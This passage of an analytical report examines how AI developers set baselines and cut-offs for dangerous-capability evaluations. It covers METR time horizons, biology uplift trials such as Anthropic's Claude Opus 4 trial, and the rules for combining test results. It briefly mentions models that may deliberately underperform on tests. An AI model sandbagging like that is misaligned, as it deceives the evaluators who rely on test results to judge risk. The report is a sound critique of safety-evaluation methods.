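When the curves are almost equally steep, the denominator is close to zero and the calculated crossing time becomes extremely large. The earlier model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. If people's success rate falls to 50% at 2 hours and their slope is 0.50, the curves cross at 128 hours. With a slope of 0.55 for people, they cross at 8,192 hours, and with 0.58, at about two billion hours. A few attempts per task are too few to estimate a slope that precisely, and the measure's actual values range from 36 minutes to billions of minutes.

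The human success rates are also doubtful. If contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, as Kwa says, their success curve is too low and the model's curve crosses it at too long a task length. A developer that used this measure would risk overstating the model's ability by almost any amount and raising a false alarm.

### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), Nathan Witkin disputes a common reading of the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Defenders of the chart often argue that other tests show similar growth. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to areas such as scientific questions, self-driving and computer use. METR warned that each result was noisy but found a similar trend overall.

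Witkin, replying to readers at Transformer, does not accept this as confirmation, because agreement between measurements proves little when they have the same faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times in those other tests, the tasks are about as unrealistic as METR's, and AI companies train their models aggressively for all of these tests.

METR concedes much of this. Kwa writes that people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He also explains that realistic tasks are hard to build because companies can train a model on any task that a computer can mark, so a test made of such tasks will probably overestimate performance at work to some extent. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop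 substantially when the marking covers all of the work, not just what a program can check.

Kwa still defends the long-run trend. Adding random error to the human times barely changed it in METR's tests, and horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, which timing errors could not have produced. METR's argument is the stronger one on this point. However, timing the tasks more accurately would not address Witkin's point about training. If companies train models on work that resembles METR's suite, horizons on the suite will grow faster than horizons on other work.

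Some evidence from inside the companies points that way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons in METR's terms with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam used figures others extrapolated from a general index of model ability, not METR's measurements, and because the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to the curve. But the timing errors described above are far too small to explain the gap.

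Clear instructions and automatic marking make METR's tasks easier than most real work of the same length, so the tasks are better suited to ruling a capability out than to ruling it in. Hacking is a partial exception because it is usually obvious whether a hack has succeeded.

### The cost of timing longer tasks

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To measure longer horizons, it needed longer tasks, which take people a long time to complete.

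The cost of timing people rises in proportion to the length of the tasks. At an assumed $100 an hour, having four people attempt each of 30 tasks costs $480,000 if the tasks take 40 hours and $1.9 million if they take 160. If half the attempts fail and METR wants four successes per task, those figures double. A 160-hour task also takes each person a month of full-time work, while Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Kwa says that even for the original suite, METR did as little timing as it could because of the expense.

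METR can't save money by combining short tasks into a long one. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Every task in the suite that Kwa described was also self-contained, while most work that lasts months involves colleagues and feedback from a manager. He points out that nobody has defined how much of that help a model with a three-year horizon would be allowed.

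On November 20, 2026, METR published results on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement.

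Expert estimates make it practical to include tasks of this length, but the experts may share a bias. Suppose they judge 10-hour tasks correctly but guess 50 hours for tasks that take 100. Over that range, γ would be about 0.7, and a true doubling time of four months would appear to be nearly six months. A developer relying on the trend would overestimate how much time it had.

METR could find such a bias by timing only a sample of its long tasks. If guesses about long tasks are as noisy as the ones Barry checked, timing one successful attempt on each of about 28 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold error shared by all the guesses. At 100 hours per task and $100 an hour, that would cost about $280,000, plus the cost of any failed attempts.

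## Control groups as baselines in uplift trials

Test scores and time horizons compare a model with people who work without it, but most biological thresholds concern how much more a person could do with the model's help. Uplift trials measure this directly. Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they worry might misuse the model, decide at random who may use it, and give everyone the same task. The results of the control group, which works without the model, are the human baseline.

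Random assignment makes the groups with and without the model similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in performance too large to be chance must come from access to the model. Unlike the virologists who set the VCT baseline, the control group represents novices and shows what they could do without the model. The trial will understate the model's usefulness if the control group does unusually well, and overstate it if the group does unusually badly.

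*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also running the model on the task alone. If the model does no better with a user than by itself, the user may only be passing on its answers. If it does better by itself, users are failing to get the best results it can produce, and the uplift could grow as they gain practice, even if the model stays the same.

Few developers publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although Vaccaro and colleagues also discuss studies by OpenAI and Meta.

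### Differences, ratios and odds

Evaluators can state uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If *C* is the control group's average result and *A* is the assisted group's, then

difference = *A* − *C*

ratio = *A* / *C*

A rise in the success rate from 20% to 100% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% are both fivefold, but the first is 80 percentage points and the second is 0.4. If 1,000 people each made one attempt, the first rise would add 800 successes and the second would add 4.

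The difference is therefore the better guide to added harm when it applies to real attacks, but it rarely does, because a real attack is much harder than a test task. If both groups' real chances of success were a hundred times lower, an 80-point difference would shrink to 0.8 points, while the ratio would stay at five. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it has no units, which lets evaluators compare unlike tasks. But the ratio stays the same in real attacks only if the extra difficulty reduces both groups' chances by the same proportion. It may not, since a model that explains every written step may be no help when a cell culture is contaminated.

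The ratio is infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person in the assisted group does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, and want it to receive the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, an infinite ratio can easily arise by chance. If novices have a 10% chance of success without the model, a control group of nine has a 39% chance of having no successes.

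Some trials report odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the trial mentioned earlier, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Readers can easily mistake that for 4.7 times the chance. If 1% of a control group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 4.5% with the model, or 4.5 times the chance. If 50% succeeded, it would mean 82%, or only 1.6 times the chance.

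The baseline also determines how many people a trial needs. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold ratio as an example. By the usual approximation, detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 33% takes about 53 people in each group, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 4,900. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. The median study they discussed had 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000 in total. Trials therefore have to use tasks on which a fair number of people make progress unaided, which limits how large the ratio can be.

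### Anthropic's fivefold cut-off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting firms. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, along with its extended reasoning and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

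The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 5-fold or more would add significant risk, and that the risk would stay acceptable at 2.8-fold or less.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial, a fivefold gain over the control group. A plan can't score more than 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control group's average, and a fivefold gain is impossible once that average exceeds 20%. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced a ratio of four.

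Anthropic also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the groups, it could not be met either, because with the control group at 25% the difference could be at most 0.75. It would also be redundant, because a difference of 0.8 is possible only if the control group averages 20% or less, and any such result also meets the fivefold criterion.

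The problem seems to come from applying a figure for real-world risk to a written exercise. Few unaided novices could acquire a biological weapon, so a fivefold gain in their real chances is possible. On a rubric that gives credit for each sensible step, the same novices start at 25%, so their score can at most quadruple. Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for the real scenario, and says it kept a similar cut-off to be conservative. The 2.8-fold mark it uses to rule the capability out is conservative, but a rule-in mark that no result can reach is not.

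The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's average. The table shows the ratio recalculated at the reported average, at both ends of the ±13-point range, and at 20%, above which a fivefold gain is impossible.

| Control average | Opus 4 (63%) | Sonnet 4 (42%) | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 38% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

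If the control group had averaged 12%, Opus 4 would have passed the fivefold mark and Sonnet 4 would have exceeded the range that Anthropic calls acceptable. If it had averaged 38%, even a model with a perfect score would have stayed within that range. The assisted groups' plans are the same in every row. In a control group of nine, two people scoring 45 points lower each would bring the average down from 25% to 15%, which would put Sonnet 4 on the 2.8-fold line.

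The assisted group's average is uncertain as well. If the ±13 points are 95% intervals, the ratio for Opus 4 lies roughly between 1.4 and 4.4. If they are standard deviations of individual scores, it lies between about 1.8 and 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4 is above or below the rule-out mark. Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the capability out and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

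The difference is more informative here. Opus 4 raised the average by 38 points, and if the ± figures are 95% intervals, the true gain is probably between 20 and 56 points. Another measure that avoids the ceiling is the share of the remaining gap that the model closed. The control group fell 75 points short of a perfect plan, and access to Opus 4 closed about half of that gap.

All of these figures are rubric scores, not probabilities of success. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. A plan can score 63% and still have no chance of working, so a 2.53-fold rise in scores doesn't imply a 2.53-fold rise in successful attacks.

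### From written plans to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which participants did physical work instead of writing a plan. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received safety training and a high-level objective for each task, but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

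The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The 77 in the other group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

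On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a gain of 13.5 points that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Its success rate was only about 1.25 times the control group's, but that ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

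The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A fivefold gain would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of four, which the trial would almost certainly have detected.

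A modest effect on each task could still matter if it compounds. If an attack required five independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise 5.8-fold. Real steps are not independent, since people who succeed at one tend to succeed at the next. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the sequence of three central tasks was 1.32, which shows no sign of compounding. But a cut-off set for a whole attack is still too lenient for a trial of one step.

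Models raised plan scores by a large amount in one trial but raised laboratory success by little or nothing in the other. This is partly because a model can write much of a plan by itself, and the user only has to submit it. In the laboratory, the user has to carry out the advice and notice when it is wrong. The models in the laboratory trial often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that an expert might have spotted. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

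Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. The scoring also differs, since a flawed plan earns partial credit under a rubric, while finishing two of the three tasks earned none on the laboratory trial's main outcome.

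The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because both models and users have been improving. Today's models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025, so the effect could be larger now.

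A laboratory trial can also fail to detect uplift because the task is too easy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the model had little room to improve their results. The pilot suggested that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think. In the later trial, 55.3% of novices without AI grew cells, which supports that suggestion, though only for cell culture.

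*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) takes an approach between the planning exercise and the laboratory. Its participants worked on tests that evaluators normally give to models, including VCT. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience typically did one long computer-based task each. Because virologists have also taken VCT, evaluators can compare novices, novices with a model, experts and the model alone on the same test. Some participants had prompted or evaluated models before, so they may have got more out of the models than the average novice would.

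### What the control group may use

Anthropic chose an internet-only control group because it held that evaluators should compare a model with "the most easily accessible alternative", which in 2025 it took to be the internet. The principle no longer clearly supports that choice, because ordinary search engines now give AI-generated answers and anyone can download a capable model.

| The control group may use | What the trial measures | Main weakness |
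|---|---|---|
| The internet, with AI blocked | The total contribution of AI | Few people now work this way |
| Ordinary web search, including its AI answers | What the model adds to what everyone has | The baseline changes whenever the search engine does |
| An earlier or freely available model | What the new model adds to existing ones | A series of small gains can hide a large total |

None of these is right for every purpose. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that even early studies of AI coding assistants had a technological baseline, since programmers already had software that completed their lines of code. A report should name the tools the control group had, because a "twofold uplift" over a search engine is a very different finding from a twofold uplift over last year's best model.

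Keeping the control group from using AI is hard. Another practitioner expected cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where the control group has no easy way to get the drug. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed alone and 50% succeed with a model, a fivefold gain. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses an equally good model, its success rate rises to 18% and the measured ratio falls to 2.8. Under Anthropic's cut-offs, this cheating alone would change the classification from significant additional risk to acceptable risk. The difference between the groups' success rates shrinks proportionally less, from 40 percentage points to 32.

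Hong and colleagues supplied locked-down laptops and phones and blocked AI sites on the network. In their exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The practitioners also suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

People may also refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) reported this problem in its research on how much AI speeds up software developers. Its study was probably missing the most active AI users, mainly because developers had come to expect more from the tools, though METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the average gain. A biology trial that bars half its participants from using chatbots for eight weeks could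 lose the most practised users in the same way.

The assisted group's tools can also change. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and the AI group could use them from then on. One practitioner found, while planning a cybersecurity study, that a model began to refuse more requests after an update. A trial that lasts for months may therefore measure the effect of several models, or several versions of one.

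### When evaluators estimate the baseline

Control groups are especially hard to arrange when the concern is misuse by experts. This difficulty matters more now that developers have begun to conclude that their models can help beginners. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The open question was whether it could replace the experts needed to develop a new one. Such experts are rare, and a trial would need two groups of them.

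One substitute for a control group is to ask participants what they could have done without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from one such exercise in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, one involving rare-earth elements and the other viruses that infect bacteria. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an exercise with Claude Opus 5.5.

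If the participants used the full 16 hours, or two working days, these estimates imply speed-ups of about 7.5-fold and 4-fold. However, the estimates are guesses about work that nobody did, and may be no more reliable than the guesses about software tasks that Barry checked. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days might reflect a better model, different graders or longer submissions. The speed-ups also don't measure quality, and no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

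People's opinions about a model's usefulness can also depend on whether they have access to it. During the laboratory trial, the control group became more confident that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less confident that it was helping. Surveying only one group would have misled evaluators about how opinions were changing.

### The gain over existing models

If the control group uses an older model, researchers don't have to keep anyone away from AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a program that fine-tunes an AI model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour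 results, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Measuring the gain as a speed-up avoids the ceiling that distorted the ratio in Anthropic's planning trial, because a speed-up is not capped at 100%. But the figure depends on the point at which the groups are compared. If the Opus 4.6 group had almost stopped improving by the eighth hour, it might have needed far more than 1.8 times as long to match the Fable 5 group's final result. The hours also include only active human work, so the saving in calendar time could be larger or smaller, depending on how long each model works unattended.

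The 1.8-fold figure is Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6, and the pilot had no unaided group to show how much Opus 4.6 contributes. If Opus 4.6 makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up from Fable 5 is about 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7-fold. If Opus 4.6 makes them three times as fast, the total is 5.4-fold. Policies based on how much AI accelerates research depend on this total, which a trial without an unaided group can't measure.

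The same gap in biology could let danger build up unnoticed. Suppose that 1% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and that each new model makes its users 1.5 times as likely to succeed as users of the previous one. After six models, the success rate is 11.4%, more than 11 times the rate with the internet alone. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would have measured a 1.5-fold increase each time, well below a cut-off of 2.8. A practitioner quoted by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

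Anthropic's planning trial gives a milder, real example. Under the updated rubric, uplift over internet access alone was 1.53-fold for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. If the control group had used Sonnet 3.7, the measured uplift of Opus 4 would have been about 1.65-fold. That is slightly less than Sonnet 4's uplift over internet access alone, which Anthropic considered low enough to rule out the capability.

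There is still a good case for measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, because that is the only part a developer controls when deciding whether to release the model. Suppose a model that anyone can download gives novices a 10% chance of success, and a new one would give them 11%. Among 1,000 attackers, withholding the new model prevents about 10 successes, because the other 100 attackers would succeed using the existing model. Restrictions also block legitimate biologists. With an internet-only control group, almost all of the 110 successes would be attributed to the new model, and the restrictions would seem far more effective than they are.

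The argument holds only if attackers can actually use the alternative. A model with downloadable weights qualifies, because nobody can recall it. A competitor's model behind strong safeguards does not, and neither does the developer's own previous model if the developer could restrict or withdraw it. Without this condition, every developer could use the others' latest models as its baseline, and all of them could keep releasing slightly more dangerous models without any single release appearing to add much risk.

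Marginal risk is therefore the right measure for judging what one release changes, and total risk for judging whether existing defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, are still adequate. A trial can measure both with two control groups, one with AI blocked and one with the best freely available model. Adding the second control group to a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would mean recruiting about 76 more novices.

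## How cut-offs are chosen and combined

The uplift trial was one of ten biology tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 before releasing the model in May 2025. Most of the tests had their own cut-offs, which came from several sources. The model scored above some cut-offs and below others, and Anthropic had to base a single decision about safeguards on these mixed results.

### Where the number comes from

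The simplest cut-off is a human score. On VCT, Anthropic used the virologists' average of 22.1%, whereas OpenAI now uses 31%. Both companies assume that a model that scores as well as an expert could help a novice as much as the expert could.

A panel of experts can instead set the cut-off by judgement. Examiners in education often use the Angoff method, in which each panellist imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The cut-off is the average of these estimates across all questions and panellists.

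On the invented virology test, the borderline candidate would be the weakest adviser who could still get a beginner past a failed experiment. Suppose a panellist gives that adviser a 60% chance on each of 20 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 30. The panellist's cut-off is then

(20 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.2) / 50 = 36%

This method ties the cut-off directly to the ability that matters, which a human average does not. The ten virologists averaged 40%, but an adviser who scored 25% might be useful enough to a beginner. However, it assumes the panellists can judge how hard a question is for somebody less able. If they overestimate the adviser's chances, the cut-off will be too high and may cause false reassurance.

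Panellists who disagree can revise their figures in Delphi rounds, a procedure that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The panellists submit estimates anonymously, read a summary of the group's figures and reasons, and estimate again. Five panellists who start at 24, 30, 36, 42 and 58% might move to 32, 34, 36, 38 and 42%. The mean would fall only from 38% to 36.4%, but the range would shrink from 34 percentage points to 10. Anonymity stops a senior panellist from dominating, but the whole panel can still share a mistake.

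A cut-off derived from a risk estimate starts with the amount of harm a developer will tolerate. If attackers make *a* attempts a year, each with a chance *p* of success, and each success does harm *H*, the expected harm is *apH* a year. A model that multiplies the chance of success by *u* adds (*u* − 1)*apH*. To keep this addition within a limit *T*, the developer needs

*u* ≤ 1 + *T* / (*apH*)

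Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, for an expected 10 deaths a year. A limit of 18 additional deaths a year then gives a cut-off of 2.8-fold, which happens to match Anthropic's rule-out figure. But nobody knows the chance of a successful biological attack to within a factor of two, and the cut-off would be 1.9-fold if the true chance were 0.2% and 4.6-fold if it were 0.05%.

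The developer must also connect uplift on a test to uplift in the real world. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how the two are related and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. A cut-off based on the computing power used in training would be easier to apply, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it a poorer guide to risk than a model's capabilities.

Evaluators can also use an earlier model's score as the cut-off. Anthropic did this on a set of "creative biology" questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The test had no human baseline, though its makers expected experts to score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41%, and Anthropic treated a similar score as weak evidence that a model lacked the capability.

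Judging a new model by comparing it with an earlier one assumes that the earlier model was safe and that the test can detect a real advance on it. Opus 4 scored 45% ± 8 points, compared with 41% ± 10 for Sonnet 3.7. If these are 95% intervals, the results are compatible with a gain of up to about 17 points. Another reason Anthropic did not treat the result as strong evidence is the "boiling frog" problem, in which small gains between successive models add up to a large one.

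### Safety margins

If evaluators believe a score of 60% would indicate danger, they should act at a lower score, because users may get better performance from the model than the evaluators did. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In its policy, OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound on the results of models that may deliberately underperform on tests.

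Evaluators need a further margin for progress if they do not test every new version. A simple rule is

cut-off = dangerous score − expected gain from better elicitation − monthly progress × months until the next test

Suppose better elicitation could add 10 points, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the next test is four months away. The cut-off is then 60 − 10 − 8 = 42%. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the evaluators must either lower the cut-off to 34% or keep it at 42% and test every two months.

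The expected gain from elicitation is hard to estimate. Changing the scaffold raised o1's score on PaperBench by 11 points but lowered another model's score. The margin also depends on whether outsiders are likely to try harder than the developer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because others may put far more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than Google puts into assessing the risk. For AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, so it may also judge a model by how much Google's own research has sped up.

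### Why evaluators should fix the cut-off first

In an earlier example, a model scored 30% on a test where ten experts averaged 25.2% and the third-best expert scored 31%. Evaluators who choose between these cut-offs after seeing the model's score can defend either one, so they can reach whichever conclusion they prefer. A developer that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer 31%. If the evaluators choose before the test, they can't know which cut-off will favour release.

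OpenAI requires its "indicative thresholds" to be set in advance, but evaluators also need to decide beforehand what will happen if a model crosses one. In May 2025, Anthropic used a programming task to test whether it could rule out the ability to do software work that takes people two to eight hours, with a cut-off of success in 20% of attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling the ability out.

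Sonnet 4 crossed one of the two cut-offs for this level but stayed below the other, which was on a test that used real software repairs. Anthropic released it with ordinary safeguards, so in effect crossing one cut-off was not enough to require stronger safeguards.

### How the combination rule can decide the outcome

Suppose a model takes six independent tests and has a 20% chance of crossing the cut-off on each. If crossing any one of them triggers stronger safeguards, the chance that this happens is

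1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74%

If the model has to cross all six, the chance is 0.2<sup>6</sup>, or about one in 16,000.

Real tests are not independent, because a model that does well on one biology test tends to do well on others. In the extreme case, where a model crosses either every cut-off or none, all the rules give the same 20%. For a more realistic case, suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of crossing each cut-off and a dangerous model has an 80% chance.

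| Cut-offs a model must cross | 20% chance on each test: triggers safeguards | Safe model: false alarm | Dangerous model: false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 74% | 26% | Less than 0.01% |
| At least two | 34% | 3% | 0.2% |
| At least three | 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| At least four | 2% | Less than 0.01% | 10% |
| All six | 0.006% | Almost never | 74% |

Requiring a model to cross two or three cut-offs works well here because all six tests measure the same underlying ability. If each test covers a different obstacle to making a weapon, the right rule depends on the attacker. A beginner stuck at every step needs a model that can help with all of them, but a trained biologist stuck at one step needs help only with that one. Requiring a model to cross every cut-off would miss the danger from the biologist.

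An "any test" rule also discourages thorough testing, because each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% with six independent tests, evaluators would have to reduce the chance on each test to about 0.9%. They would have to raise the cut-offs to do this, and a dangerous model would then be more likely to score below them.

Developers have not agreed on a rule for combining evidence. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging all the evidence together, but acknowledges that it is unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model has reached a threshold. Relying on judgement lets evaluators give less weight to a poor test, but makes their decisions hard for outsiders to predict or check.

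### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Under a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic had to decide which AI Safety Level (ASL) applied to Opus 4. ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons capable of mass harm. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The table leaves out the uplift trial and two exercises in which experts questioned the model, because those exercises had no fixed cut-off.

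| Test | Level | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | ASL-3 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | Not stated | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | ASL-3 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | Not stated | 72%, success within five attempts |
| VCT | ASL-3 | 22.1% | Average of expert virologists | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge | ASL-3 | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | Expert answers and a chosen share of 80% | 17 of 33 |
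| Evading DNA-order screening | ASL-3 | Complete success for at least one of ten pathogens | The task itself | No complete success |
| LAB-Bench | ASL-3 | Human level on all four parts | Human baselines published with the test | Three of four |
| Creative biology | ASL-4 | On a par with Sonnet 3.7's 41% | Earlier model | 45% |
| Computational biology | ASL-4 | Lower marks on six tasks | Outside partners | Clearly below on four |

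If the two long virology tasks count as one test, Opus 4 clearly crossed the cut-off on two of the five ASL-3 tests. An "any test" rule would have required stronger safeguards, while a majority rule or an "all tests" rule would not. Anthropic cannot have been using an "any test" rule, because it had released Sonnet 3.7 with ordinary safeguards even though that model had also beaten the virologists' average on VCT.

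Two of the results below the cut-off are less reassuring than they look. On the bioweapons knowledge questions, Anthropic described a score of 17 out of 33 as well below the threshold of concern, and the cut-off was 27. But a model as good as the experts would be expected to score only 16 or 17, if there were no ties and each question was equally likely to go either way, and it would have about a one in 6,000 chance of reaching 27. The cut-off therefore requires a model far better than the experts, although it sounds like expert level. Ties would make 27 easier to reach, and Anthropic also considered the human grading unreliable.

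LAB-Bench has a similar problem, because Anthropic required human level on all four parts. A model equal to the human baseline would have an even chance of reaching it on each part, and so only a one-in-16 chance of reaching it on all four if the parts were independent. Opus 4 fell well short on one part, interpreting scientific figures, which some users could do for themselves. If Anthropic had required human level on only three parts, Opus 4 would have crossed the cut-off on three of the five tests, a majority.

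Cut-offs of 50% and 80% also mean little unless evaluators state how many attempts they allow. If attempts on the second virology task were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 72% chance of success within five attempts means about a 22% chance on a single attempt. On creative biology, Anthropic averaged the scores of the model's answers because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have raised Opus 4's score from 45% to 81%.

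Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold, though it did not claim that it had. The model did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology tasks, and the experts who questioned it found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. The uplift result was also too close to the cut-off to be conclusive. But the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic did rule out ASL-4, mainly because Opus 4 was little better than Sonnet 3.7 on the harder tests.

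Sonnet 4 also beat the virologists' average, and scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks. Both scores were above the rule-out mark, in the range where Anthropic's procedure required further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out ASL-3 for it, partly because experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and its measured uplift was smaller than Opus 4's. However, the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable.

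Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, could not tell where the uplift cut-offs came from. They also noted that no plan could reach the fivefold cut-off unless scores above 100% were possible. They accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but doubt that it explains why developers leave out basic facts such as the range of possible scores. Developers also have an incentive to test lightly or report selectively, so Ho and Berg suggest trusting outside evaluators more.

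They still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified. In their view, developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but the tests did show that the danger was plausible, which was enough to support adding safeguards. Their criticisms are more damaging to the decision on Sonnet 4, because a developer needs better evidence to clear a model than to add safeguards as a precaution.

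### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers

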